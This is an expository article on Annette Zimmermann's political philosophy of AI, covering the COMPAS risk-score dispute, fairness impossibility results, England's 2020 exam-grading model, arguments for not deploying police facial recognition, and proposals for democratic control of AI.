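# Annette Zimmermann on algorithmic injustice and democratic control of AI

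## Zimmermann's work and the problem it started from

Annette Zimmermann is a political philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who writes about justice, democracy and artificial intelligence (AI). Zimmermann's main thesis is that deciding whether and where to use AI is a political act, so the public should have a real say before anyone deploys a system. The work began with a narrower subject, computer programs that score defendants, patients, job applicants or pupils using past records about other people.

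Zimmermann received a doctorate from Oxford in 2018, held a postdoctoral fellowship at Princeton until 2020 and lectured at York until 2022 before moving to Wisconsin, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Dr. Annette Zimmermann*. The institute, a Berlin centre for research on digital society, hosted Zimmermann as a guest researcher from October 2025 to June 2026. Zimmermann was also deputy professor of political philosophy at the University of Bayreuth for that academic year, according to the university's *Welcome Annette Zimmermann!* (2025).

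The main texts, in order of date:

- 2019: *AI Ethics: Seven Traps*, a blog post by Zimmermann and Bendert Zevenbergen on common mistakes in debates about the ethics of AI.
- 2020: Zimmermann, Di Rosa and Kim's *Technology Can't Fix Algorithmic Injustice*, a Boston Review essay that calls for wider democratic oversight of AI.
- 2020: Zimmermann's *The A-level results injustice shows why algorithms are never neutral*, a New Statesman essay on a model that set school grades.
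- 2021: Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's *Proceed with Caution*, a journal article on relying on algorithms in an unjust society.
- 2021: *Stop Building Bad AI*, a Boston Review essay on whether some AI tools are worth having at all.
- 2022: Zimmermann, Vredenburgh and Lazar's *The Political Philosophy of Data and AI*, the introduction to a special issue of the Canadian Journal of Philosophy.
- 2024: *The algorithmic is political*, an interview with the Boston Review editor Matt Lord that returns to the 2021 essay.
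- 2025: Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues' *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, a conference paper that answers sceptics.
- 2026: Zimmermann's *Democratizing AI*, the first book, which Manchester University Press listed for August.

### Scores from other people's pasts

The 2020 Boston Review essay lists the areas where such programs were already in use: criminal justice, policing, hiring, credit scoring, school assignment, health care and public benefits. The programs work in much the same way in each area. A developer takes records of people whose outcome is known, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan, looks for the features that went along with the outcome, and turns them into a rule. Applied to a new person's features, the rule produces a number, usually an estimate of how likely the outcome is for that person. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point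 out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that this number is usually one input to a larger process, such as a judge's ruling or a doctor's choice of treatment.

The best-known example is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. The company Northpointe built it to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. It uses a person's criminal file and an interview to rate their risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

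In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, where officials used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Its reporters obtained the scores for 2013 and 2014 and searched public records for a new arrest within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the results for 7,214 people, with any score above "low" counting as a prediction that the person would reoffend:

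| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not arrested again, but rated medium or high | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| Arrested again, but rated low | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Share of those rated medium or high who were arrested again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the first two rows. Black defendants who were not arrested again were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher risk, while white defendants who were arrested again were more likely than Black ones to have been labelled lower risk. Northpointe based its defence on the third row, which shows that a higher score predicted a new arrest about equally well for both groups. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company, which now sells the tool under the equivant brand, "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias. It called the gap in errors "a natural consequence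 of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores differ. ProPublica agreed that one would expect more Black defendants in the higher categories, since as a group they were more likely to be arrested again, but replied that this was "not the whole story".

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing mistake had inflated the share of reoffenders in the data set from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affects the two sides unequally. Correcting it barely changes the first two rows but does change the third, whose percentages are probably too high.

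### What the Wisconsin court decided

Two months after ProPublica's article, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on a different complaint about COMPAS. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His presentence report included COMPAS scores, which were high on all three risk scales, and the trial judge cited them among the reasons for refusing probation. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

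Loomis appealed on the ground of due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedure. He objected that defendants cannot check how the score is calculated because Northpointe treats its formula as a trade secret, that the score rests on group data although the law promises an individual sentence, and that it takes gender into account. He did not object on the basis of race. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It found it sufficient that Loomis could verify the answers entered into the tool, such as the number of past arrests, and dispute the resulting score.

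The court did set limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings, including one that some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk. The opinion used ProPublica's findings only as a reason for caution.

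A Harvard Law Review comment, *State v. Loomis* (2017), doubted that judges would heed the warnings. The warnings do not tell a judge how strong the criticisms are or how far to discount the score, and the comment cites research in which people seldom defy an algorithm's recommendation. People also "anchor" on whatever figure is in front of them, however weak. The wider tendency to trust an automated output more than one should, even against other evidence, is usually called automation bias. According to L&S Magazine, which Zimmermann's college at Wisconsin publishes, much of Zimmermann's research concerns this bias, with reoffending scores as a frequent example. None of this proves that the score changed Loomis's sentence. The trial judge said that the sentence would have been the same without it, but if anchoring works as the comment describes, a judge is not well placed to know.

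### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica and Northpointe could disagree without either having made an arithmetic error. Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people that differ only in how many reoffend, 500 in the first and 200 in the second. The tool performs equally well in both groups by two sensible tests. It flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

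| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders whom the tool flags | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| All people whom the tool flags | 500 | 200 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly flags | 200 of 500 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

A person who will never reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, even though the tool has no setting that treats the groups differently. The tool flags more people in the group where more people reoffend. Because the same share of flags is wrong in both groups, that group gets more wrong flags, and they are spread over fewer people who do not reoffend.

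Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the relation into one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, FNR (false negative rate) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, and FPR (false positive rate) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags. The equation gives an FPR of 1 × 0.67 × 0.6, or 40%, for the first group and 0.25 × 0.67 × 0.6, or 10%, for the second. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ unless the tool flags no one wrongly.

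An official could equalize the rates of wrongful flags, but this would create another disparity between the groups. The official could lower the first group's rate to 10% by raising the threshold for a flag there, until the tool flags only 75 of the 500 reoffenders and 50 of the others. A flag would still be right 60% of the time, but the tool would now miss 85% of reoffenders in the first group and 40% in the second. Alternatively, better information might let the tool catch the same 300 reoffenders in the first group with only 50 wrongful flags. A flag would then mean an 86% chance of reoffending in the first group and 60% in the second, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to interpret the same label differently depending on the person's group.

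In the Broward County data, the reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so scores that were equally predictive for both groups had to produce some imbalance in their error rates. Chouldechova found that the imbalance persisted when the cut-off for "high risk" was raised from 4 to 7, which some of ProPublica's critics had preferred.

Kleinberg and colleagues reached a similar result for scores that are probabilities. Their first condition is calibration, which means that in each group, about 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score. This is stricter than requiring equal accuracy among the people flagged. The imaginary tool above fails it, since 40% of the unflagged people in the first group reoffend and only 10% in the second. The other two conditions are that future reoffenders have the same average score in both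 groups, and that non-reoffenders do too. All three conditions can hold together only if the tool predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal, and they can nearly hold only if one of those two cases is nearly true. The theorem covers any method of assigning risk scores, including a panel of human judges who estimate each defendant's risk as a number.

The mathematics therefore explains why Northpointe and ProPublica disagree, but it doesn't settle which measure of fairness should take priority. Northpointe's figure measures how likely a person with a given score is to be arrested again, which is what an official wants to know. A defendant who is not going to reoffend has more reason to care about ProPublica's figure, which measures how often the tool wrongly labels such people as likely reoffenders. The statistician Andrew Gelman made much the same point to ProPublica, saying that a score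 might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. A larger data set could not show which perspective should weigh more when liberty is at stake. Chouldechova, a statistician, calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

### "The algorithmic is political"

Zimmermann's work starts from there. The phrase "the algorithmic is political" was the title of a research project at Princeton, then of the 2024 interview, and is now the title of a second book in progress. The Harvard Kennedy School summarises it as the view that we should resist the idea that AI is value-neutral.

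The New Statesman essay uses England's 2020 A-level grades as its example. After school exams were cancelled that summer, the regulator Ofqual used a statistical model to set grades from each school's recent results and each pupil's earlier ones. *A-level results* (Elbanna and Engesmo, 2020) reports that nearly 40% of grades came out below the teachers' assessments and that the government dropped the model after protests. Zimmermann does not object to abstraction as such, since a crude model may be enough if the aim is to even out the difference between schools that inflate grades and schools that do not. But a strong pupil at a school that had only lately improved was disadvantaged by the school's earlier results, while a pupil at a school with a long record of success benefited from them. A model of this kind denies people the benefit of the doubt, some more than others. For Zimmermann,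 which questions people use the numbers to answer "depends on political assumptions and priorities".

That essay is about exams, but COMPAS fits the description closely. Someone chose reoffending as the thing to predict. Nobody can observe reoffending directly, so someone chose to measure it by arrests, which depend on what the police do as well as on what the person does. Someone also drew the line between low and medium risk. Any such line weighs one kind of error against the other, and the estimates that Chouldechova cites give a missed reoffender anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times the weight of a wrongful flag. The use of the score matters too, because a mistaken high score does very different harm when it brings a longer sentence than when it brings a place in a treatment programme, even if the score and the error rate are the same.

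Both theorems assume that one group reoffends, or at least gets arrested, more often than another. A political philosopher will want to know why these base rates differ. One possible answer is structural injustice, which is unfair disadvantage that many institutions and practices produce together, without anyone having to intend it. Housing, schooling, hiring and policing can each raise a group's arrest rate a little, and the total then appears in the data simply as a fact about the group's members. In the American Philosophical Association's *APA Member Interview*, Zimmermann says that machine learning can magnify such patterns as well as reproduce them. *Proceed with Caution* bases its argument about fair procedure on this idea.

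Zimmermann and colleagues set out a wider programme in the 2022 introduction. Some of the problems are old ones on a new scale, such as when it is permissible to judge a person by a statistical generalisation. They think others are new. Theories of legitimate authority developed around the state and its elected officials, and they apply poorly to companies that hold comparable power without authorisation from any electorate. They want philosophers to learn how the technology works and to avoid undue optimism or pessimism about it. They also want philosophers to ask whether improving a tool is the right remedy, or whether a change outside the tool would better protect the people subject to it.

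Human judges and examiners also work from contestable aims and poor measures, and the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues applies to them as much as to software. So the value judgments in a score are not by themselves a reason to prefer a human judge. Zimmermann's modest answer, in the 2020 interview, is that justice may sometimes require people to go through the difficulty of arguing with each other, "as the fallible decision-makers that we are", even when a tool could have settled the question for them.

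## Algorithmic injustice and the case for not using some AI

Human judges face the same conflict between fairness measures as software does, so an argument against leaving decisions to software needs some other ground. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach find it in procedural justice, the fairness of how someone reaches a decision as distinct from the fairness of the outcome. Critics of algorithms often object to the outcomes while granting that the procedure is fair, since one rule applies to everybody. *Proceed with Caution* is an argument against granting even that. It runs roughly as follows:

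1. A just procedure treats relevantly similar cases alike.
2. In an unjust society, whether two cases are relevantly similar depends partly on how injustice has affected the people in them.
3. A predictive algorithm left to itself compares people only by the features that help it predict, so its picture of similarity is too crude.
4. Correcting that picture takes moral deliberation, which only human beings can do.
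5. People who rely on an algorithm without deliberating therefore run a serious risk of acting unjustly.

The rule that like cases should be treated alike goes back to Aristotle. Its critics call it empty because any two people are alike in some ways and different in others, and nobody can apply the rule without first deciding which ways count. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach accept this and conclude that whoever trains a model has already made that decision, knowingly or not.

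Their main example is a US mortgage lender that uses machine learning to estimate each applicant's risk of default. The lender obeys the law against using race or gender. Suppose that the estimates are accurate and that applicants with equal risk get the same decision. One applicant is a single mother whose career has gaps because she could not find affordable childcare. Two others are a couple who live in a district that was once redlined, meaning that lenders refused loans there on racial grounds. Its schools are underfunded and a polluting highway runs close by. A fourth applicant has had fewer such disadvantages, or none, and is just as likely to default. The system rejects all four, which treats like cases alike only if credit risk is the only thing that makes applicants alike.

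Structural injustice is a confounder here, a hidden factor that affects both the features that go into the model, such as a postcode, and the risk the model estimates. This does not make the predictions worse. The postcode predicts default for as long as the injustice lasts, and would stop predicting it if the injustice ended. High accuracy is therefore compatible with the unfairness the authors describe, and may even depend on it.

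A lender could answer that credit risk is the relevant similarity, since its business is getting money back, not repairing the housing market. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach reply that racial discrimination in lending has had lasting effects, which limits what lenders may ignore now. They seem right about the history, but they hardly discuss the harm that approval could do to the borrower. The single mother in their example really is a high risk, and if she is approved and defaults, she may lose the house. Easier terms or help from social services, which they also say a lender should consider, might suit her better than approval alone.

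### Why fairness formulas do not settle it

Hiding race and gender from a model doesn't solve the problem, because other data carry the same information. For example, redlined districts are hotter because they have more pavement and fewer trees, so a model could learn to mark applicants down for living in a hotter neighbourhood. Hiding the data also stops anyone from measuring how much race affects the outputs, which Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach consider the more serious fault.

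Computer scientists know this and have moved on to measures that use the protected data, such as equal error rates across groups. One measure, from Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, puts the rule about like cases into a formula:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, M(x) and M(y) are their chances of each outcome, D is the distance between those chances, and d is the distance between the people on a scale from 0 to 1. If d measures only credit risk, the single mother and the fourth applicant are at distance 0 and must have the same chance of a loan. If d also measures the reasons for each applicant's risk, they might be 0.4 apart, and their chances could then differ by up to 40 percentage points. The formula works with either definition of d and doesn't determine which one to use. It also only limits how much their chances can differ, so a lender who treats the two applicants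 identically satisfies it in both cases.

Group measures require a similar choice, because someone has to decide which groups count and how to handle people who belong to several. Adding up separate disadvantages can get the facts wrong. In an example borrowed from the philosopher Katharine Jenkins, Black women have paid work at higher rates than either white women or Black men, because economic pressure pushes them into jobs such as domestic service. A separate category for Black women helps with that problem, but it doesn't account for how the same refusal can do more damage to one applicant than to another, depending on what else goes wrong in her life as a result.

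Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think many of the measures could be improved, and they do not conclude that the measures are useless. They worry more about the people who use them, because those at an institution that has passed a fairness test may believe that their work is done.

### What caution asks of the person who reads a score

They call stopping too early doxastic negligence, from the Greek word for belief. A loan officer is doxastically negligent if the officer forms a belief about how to treat an applicant purely on the basis of an algorithm's output, without any further thought about whether that output should be decisive. The officer can be negligent even if the belief is right, just as a driver can be negligent in running a red light without hitting anyone.

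Caution also means attending to higher-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about one's own estimates. A loan officer who thinks an applicant has a 20% chance of default is uncertain in the ordinary sense. If the officer also doubts that 20% is the right figure for this applicant, that doubt is higher-order uncertainty.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach want the officer to ask what options exist besides yes and no, how badly a refusal would hurt this applicant compared with another, and whether the officer's own biases are influencing the decision. If the officer is reasonably sure that injustice has held back one of two seemingly similar applicants, that applicant should get a more lenient rate. If the officer is unsure, they should suspend judgement and gather more information, taking the applicant's privacy into account. Meanwhile, the applicant should get the benefit of the doubt under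 a blanket rule.

The authors argue that a bank could follow this advice and keep operating, even though injustice affects nearly every decision of this sort. They say suspending belief is different from doing nothing, since a lender can approve more loans to disadvantaged groups and treat its refusals as open to revision. They also argue that efficiency matters little compared with procedural injustice on a massive scale.

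### England's exam grades

England's 2020 exam results are a good test of all this, because the regulator, Ofqual, published so much about them. Its *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method. In each subject, teachers gave every pupil a grade and a rank. A model then predicted how many of each grade the school would get from its past results in the subject, adjusting for whether the 2020 pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. Pupils received these grades in rank order, starting with the highest. The teachers' grades counted only in small classes.

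Suppose 30 pupils at a hypothetical school take a subject in which one in ten has usually earned an A or better. New teachers have improved the course, and the school now expects eight As. The pupils' earlier exam results are ordinary, so the model still predicts three, and the pupil ranked fifth gets a B. She could have got an A only by ranking two places higher. In the terms of *Proceed with Caution*, the model treats her as similar to whoever came fifth in earlier years.

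Ofqual had considered such schools. It looked at GCSE results, which pupils usually get at 16, and found that only 0.8% of schools had beaten the average national change in both 2015 and 2016, while 8.5% had gone up and then down or the reverse. A model that projected trends forward would often have been wrong. Raising grades only at improving schools would have favoured their pupils because of improvements that might not have continued. Ofqual consulted on leaving trends out, and 45% of respondents agreed, with 29% neutral. So people did deliberate about pupils like the one in the example and decided against her, but they were considering a rule for all schools. The model had no step at which anyone asked whether that rule suited her school.

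Zimmermann described the damage more harshly in a 2021 Princeton Engineering podcast, *When It's Best to Let A.I. Go Unused*, saying that a pupil might go "from an A to a fail" and that students of colour and working-class students suffered especially. But Ofqual reports that of the 718,276 A-level grades, 35.6% fell one grade below the teacher's, 3.3% fell by two and only 0.2%, or about 1,400, by three or more. A drop from A to a fail is five grades, so it must have been very rare. Still, about two-thirds of pupils had at least one grade below their teacher's, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), and a single lower grade can lose someone a university place.

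The claim about working-class students is harder to support. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) divides pupils into three groups of roughly equal size by a measure of income deprivation. These are the gaps between the best-off and worst-off groups, in percentage points:

| Share of grades at | 2019 exams | Teachers' grades, 2020 | Model's grades, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or above | 7.6 | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| C or above | 7.7 | 4.3 | 6.4 |

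The model lowered the teachers' grades more for poorer pupils at grade C and more for richer pupils at grade A. Compared with 2019, the gap between the two groups narrowed at C and was almost unchanged at A. Ofqual found no evidence of systematic bias against disadvantaged pupils or those with legally protected characteristics, though it was assessing its own model. These figures count against what Zimmermann said in the podcast, but not against the argument in *Proceed with Caution* that an accurate model of an unequal society will largely reproduce the inequality.

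Private schools' share of grades at A or above rose by 5.4 percentage points on 2019, against 0.2 at sixth-form colleges. Ofqual attributes such differences mainly to class size, and the Institute for Government's *Four things government must learn from the A-level algorithm fiasco* also links them to class size. About 8% of private-school entries were in groups small enough to keep the teachers' grades, against 0.6% at sixth-form colleges, so part of the private schools' advantage came from entries the algorithm did not grade.

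### Whether people would have done better

Four days after results day, the authorities gave every pupil the higher of the two grades, so the imaginary pupil ranked fifth would have got her A. For 98% of entries the higher grade was the teacher's, so we can compare the model with human judgement. The share of grades at A or above rose by 2.4 points on 2019 under the model, and by 12.9 points under the final grades. The final grades raised that share by 17.1 points at private schools and 9.7 at sixth-form colleges, so the human grades widened that gap too, although they narrowed the class gap at grade C.

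Nobody knows which grades were more accurate, because the exams never took place, but teachers' estimates had been too high before. Ofqual cites data on 332,300 pupils from 2011, of whom 77% were estimated to get a C or better in GCSE English and 65% did. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed in 2020 had graded pupils as they would perform on a good day.

This bears on a premise of *Proceed with Caution*, that decision-makers' biases are more likely to match existing injustice than to oppose it. That premise is why Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think jumping to conclusions is so dangerous. But if it is true, giving the same people more discretion seems unwise. The blanket rule is the best protection against their biases, since it leaves less to the individual officer. The exam research suggests that the premise holds only in some cases. Teachers probably overestimate disadvantaged pupils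 more than others in general, but less among high attainers. They are also better at ranking pupils than at grading them, which is why Ofqual asked for ranks. Caution is compatible with dividing the work in this way, provided someone can still overrule the result.

Automation bias is a further difficulty, and *Proceed with Caution* offers no evidence on how often officers who deliberate catch a bad score. In the Princeton Engineering podcast, Zimmermann advises people to "intervene early and often", which means arguing about a system's goal while designing it and staying willing to withdraw it later. This shifts some of the responsibility from the officer with a queue of applicants to people with more time and power.

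The premise that only humans can deliberate has held up least well. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach had in mind systems that output a prediction, and they argue that such a system cannot consider options missing from its data. A language model from 2025 or 2026 can consider such options. Given the single mother's file, it can propose other terms, ask about childcare, and argue for and against treating her like the fourth applicant. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach do say in a footnote that their claim holds only until "trustworthy, value-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" exists, which they thought was a distant prospect.

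It is still unclear whether a lender should trust such a model's reasoning. Fluency is a weak reason for trust, since a model can write a good argument for a conclusion it reached in some other way. An officer who accepts the argument without thinking is as negligent as one who accepts a score the same way. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach could also drop the claim about ability and argue instead that a lender owes applicants a decision from a person who can answer for it. Improvements in models would not undermine that argument.

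### Asking what a tool is for

Zimmermann's *Stop Building Bad AI* is about an earlier decision, whether an institution should use an algorithm at all. Boston Review's *Redesigning AI* sums up the essay as a demand to think "not just about profit or performance, but above all about purpose". On the same theme, the interview *The algorithmic is political* questions the widespread assumption that everyone will eventually benefit if companies keep releasing AI tools and gradually improving them.

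Asking what a system is for sometimes leads to a better design. In the Princeton Engineering podcast, Zimmermann mentions medical software that relied on the past cost of care and disadvantaged Black patients, who had received less costly treatment for serious conditions. A developer could choose a different measure. In other cases, it is hard to find a good purpose. Apps that score beauty by facial symmetry may measure symmetry well, but Zimmermann asks why anyone needs them. The skills used to build them can also be used for other purposes. Megvii, the Chinese company behind one such app, worked with Huawei to test a tool for identifying members of the Uighur minority.

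Police facial recognition is Zimmermann's main example in arguing for non-deployment. Non-deployment means not building a system, not using it, or withdrawing it, whether temporarily or permanently. The tools failed more often or more seriously for Black people than for white people, and for women than for men. San Francisco banned its police and other agencies from using them in 2019. Science Friday reported that in 2020 IBM gave up the technology, and Microsoft and Amazon stopped letting police use theirs, at least until a national law was in place.

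Other companies preferred to fix the errors by adding dark-skinned faces to training sets that had too few. Zimmermann describes how a Google subcontractor collected them by offering five-dollar gift cards to Black and homeless people in cities such as Los Angeles and Atlanta. Employees later told the media they had been told to present the scan as a "selfie game", rush people through it and deny that the phone was recording their faces. Zimmermann calls this exploitation and thinks it is wrong even if the same people would later benefit from a more accurate tool.

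Yet a company could collect faces with honest consent and decent pay, so the episode is an objection to one way of improving the technology, not to improving it at all. Zimmermann's stronger argument concerns what police would do with a tool that worked. Suppose one search in 1,000 produces a false match, whatever the person's race, and police run 20,000 searches in one district and 2,000 in another of the same size. The heavily policed district gets about 20 false matches and the other gets about two, and more training data would not change that ratio. Zimmermann therefore wants both a better way to improve the tools and larger changes that make policing more equitable. Until then, the just choice is not to deploy the tools, subject to review.

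Other professions have ruled out some kinds of work. According to Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023), the American Institute of Architects barred its members in 2020 from designing spaces for execution or prolonged solitary confinement. The architect who had campaigned for the ban argued that a prison's design matters less than whether the people inside should be there.

Some tools would be objectionable even if they were accurate, because they cause expressive harm, which is the harm an act does through what it communicates. Zimmermann's example is a tool from Stanford researchers that predicts from a person's face whether they are gay. Using it endorses the idea that some people just look gay, and echoes the phrenologists and eugenicists who claimed to read character from faces and skulls. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach similarly argue that colour-blind policies can imply that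 the injustice people live with is not real.

Expressive harm is hard to weigh because people disagree about what an act communicates, and the message may fade as a tool becomes ordinary. The concern also applies more to some systems than to others. Software that guesses at character from a face revives phrenology. Police matching software doesn't do this, because it only checks a face against a photograph, so the case against it has to rest mainly on its errors and how it is used.

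Refusing a tool can also preserve an unjust status quo. Police without facial recognition still rely on eyewitnesses and hunches, and Zimmermann agrees that human decision-makers are highly biased. The reply is that automation expands a biased practice and makes people less likely to question it. That is plausible when software lets police search far more faces than before, but less so when it replaces a worse method case by case. A ban does not reform policing either, and one meant to last "until conditions change" may become permanent. The effects of refusing a tool also depend on what replaces it. When teachers' grades replaced the exam model, they helped pupils at improving schools. But they also produced the grade inflation that Ofqual had warned would be unfair to the year groups before and after, who would compete with the 2020 pupils for the same places and jobs.

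## Who should decide how AI is used

Both ways of setting the 2020 grades left somebody worse off, and ministers and a regulator switched from one to the other in four days. Zimmermann wants the public to have more power over such choices and calls this aim "democratizing AI", a phrase technology companies also use, usually to mean something else.

### What "democratizing AI" can mean

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, in *Democratising AI* (2023), distinguish four meanings of the phrase. A company can democratize the use of its chatbot by offering a free version, its development by releasing the model so that outsiders can adapt it, and its profits by sharing some of the money it earns. It democratizes governance only if people outside the company take part in decisions about the system, such as what it may do and who may buy it. The first three meanings concern access to AI or to the money,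 but democratic governance can reduce access. If the public would rather keep some kinds of AI out of general circulation, respecting that preference means restricting them, so fewer people can develop them.

Researchers, too, mostly use "democratization" to mean access. In *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues analysed papers on language technology and related fields that use words beginning with "democra". The papers most often used these words to mean that a technology was easy to get or use, without engaging with theories of democratization.

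In *How to Fight the Broligarchy by Democratizing AI*, a talk at the re:publica conference, Zimmermann (2026) says that generative AI is "at our fingertips" but not "truly in our hands". A chatbot's user chooses what to ask, but the company chooses what to train the model for, what it should refuse to do, when to withdraw it and whether to sell it to a benefits office. A user who dislikes those choices can cancel the subscription, but this doesn't help a claimant whose case the benefits office runs through the same model. A programmer with her own copy has more power than an ordinary user because she can change how that copy behaves, but she still has no say in whether the benefits office uses the model.

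The AI Now Institute has published a similar argument that a country can own powerful servers and still depend on a model that reflects the values of Silicon Valley or Beijing. In that case, spreading servers around the world has only "distributed the terminals" of a central authority.

### Why the public should have a say

The argument for democratic control starts from AI's effects on people's rights and prospects. AI scores can affect who gets a loan, a job or release before trial, and the people being scored seldom chose the system. In a 2025 interview with PBS Wisconsin, Zimmermann said that a handful of companies, "just the top five, to put it crudely", dominate the industry and decide what to deploy with little competition and almost no regulation.

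Zimmermann says that in a democracy, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In the AI industry, by contrast, a few people decide, and they benefit first even if everyone else benefits later. In the re:publica talk, Zimmermann makes a similar criticism about risk: power, wealth and information are concentrated in a small group while the risks of AI are spread widely. Zimmermann calls the result a "democratic legitimacy deficit". To remove it, citizens or their elected officials would have to decide, before a company acts, where to innovate, what resources to commit and which risks to accept.

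The claim about companies fits some of Zimmermann's cases better than others. A company can release a chatbot without asking anyone. But public authorities, not companies, chose to use COMPAS in Wisconsin and the exam model in England, and Ofqual even held a consultation. The problem in those cases was how little the people subject to the systems could influence their use.

The principle also needs a limit. Closing a supermarket branch affects the whole village, yet few people think the villagers have a right to vote on it. If AI is different, the best reason is probably that so much is at stake and that AI is so hard to avoid. That reason would apply to a bail score or a benefits decision, but not to a photo filter.

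### Before as well as after

In *Technology Can't Fix Algorithmic Injustice*, Zimmermann, Elena Di Rosa and Hochan Kim argue that a democratic critique has to look at a system both before anyone deploys it (ex ante) and once it is in use (ex post). The ex ante question is "Should we even use weak AI in this domain at all?", where weak AI means a system built for a particular task. They think that holding people to account afterwards will not reflect the concerns of those worst hit unless society as a whole, and not just the industry's employees, can first ask that question. In Eric Loomis's appeal, for example, the court had to decide whether a judge could lawfully consult his COMPAS score, not whether scoring defendants was a good idea.

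Predictive policing, one of the essay's main examples, gives another reason to ask early. The software uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will happen, and the police send patrols there. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a month, and the police discover offences in proportion to the patrols they send. If the first district starts with 60% of the patrols, it will have 60% of the recorded offences, and the software will recommend giving it 60% of the patrols again. Nobody could tell from the records that the two districts have the same amount of crime. If the police send extra patrols to whichever district looks worse, the gap grows. Residents of the first district have no false record to appeal against, because every recorded offence happened.

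In a passage reprinted on the political blog A/UK, the essay compares AI to medicines to answer developers who might say that nobody can foresee such effects. New drugs often have unexpected side effects, so companies must test them before approval and may have to recall them later. The blog also cites San Francisco's surveillance ordinance, which the city's legislators passed by 8 votes to 1. The ordinance bans facial recognition and states that decisions about funding, acquiring or using surveillance technology should come only after "meaningful public input".

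Another common objection is that AI is too complex for citizens to judge. But democracies already decide complex medical and environmental questions. In 1978, for example, Austrian voters narrowly decided against switching on a finished nuclear power station. They could make that decision without knowing how to run a reactor. In *How to really democratize AI*, a 2025 essay for the German journalism centre Publix, Zimmermann says the goal is not to turn everyone into an AI expert. Citizens also contribute values, which technical training does not supply.

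The comparison with medicines is a good argument for public control over the rules and for testing before release, but a weaker one for involving the public in each decision, which the essay also needs to support. Legislators set the rules for approving drugs, but specialists at an agency judge each drug, and there isn't a public meeting about every new one.

### Zimmermann's proposals

According to its publisher, *Democratizing AI* defends democratic control and offers a practical "playbook". Zimmermann proposes civic participation, public ownership and institutional reform as ways for the public to regain agenda-setting power, which is the power to decide which questions come up for decision. A city council that can only choose between two brands of predictive policing software lacks this power because it cannot choose to buy neither.

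Public ownership would change the most of the three proposals, because a government could direct a system instead of bargaining with its owner. But it would not guarantee a fair system, since a public regulator owned England's exam model from the start.

In the description, Zimmermann's approach is called "risk-sensitive proceduralist". Proceduralists hold that a decision's legitimacy depends on how people reached it, not only on how it turned out. "Risk-sensitive" probably means that people who bear more risk have a stronger claim to a say. In the 2020 interview *The algorithmic is political*, Zimmermann describes earlier work on people's rights when a democratic decision exposes some of them to more risk than others. If that reading is right, the approach helps with the problem of the supermarket by giving a reason to demand more public involvement in police software than in a library's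 booking system.

The re:publica talk looks to "democratic innovations", new ways of making collective decisions beyond voting or endless deliberation. Much research on AI and democracy concerns deliberation and sortition (selecting citizens by lot). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that this focus is too narrow and that researchers should instead study lasting democratic publics and how they shape collective behaviour.

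The Publix essay also looks beyond formal procedures to democratic intermediaries, giving a large role to the journalists, activists and other civil society actors who help the public reach informed collective judgments. Zimmermann's example is German policing, where several states use software from the American company Palantir under names that don't mention the company, such as HessenData in Hesse and VeRA in Bavaria. Zimmermann thinks Germans have had too little informed debate about whether they want a foreign company in their core security infrastructure, whether the software threatens fundamental rights and what the alternatives are. Journalists and activists could make such contracts visible, explain them to people without a technical background and press for public input before officials sign.

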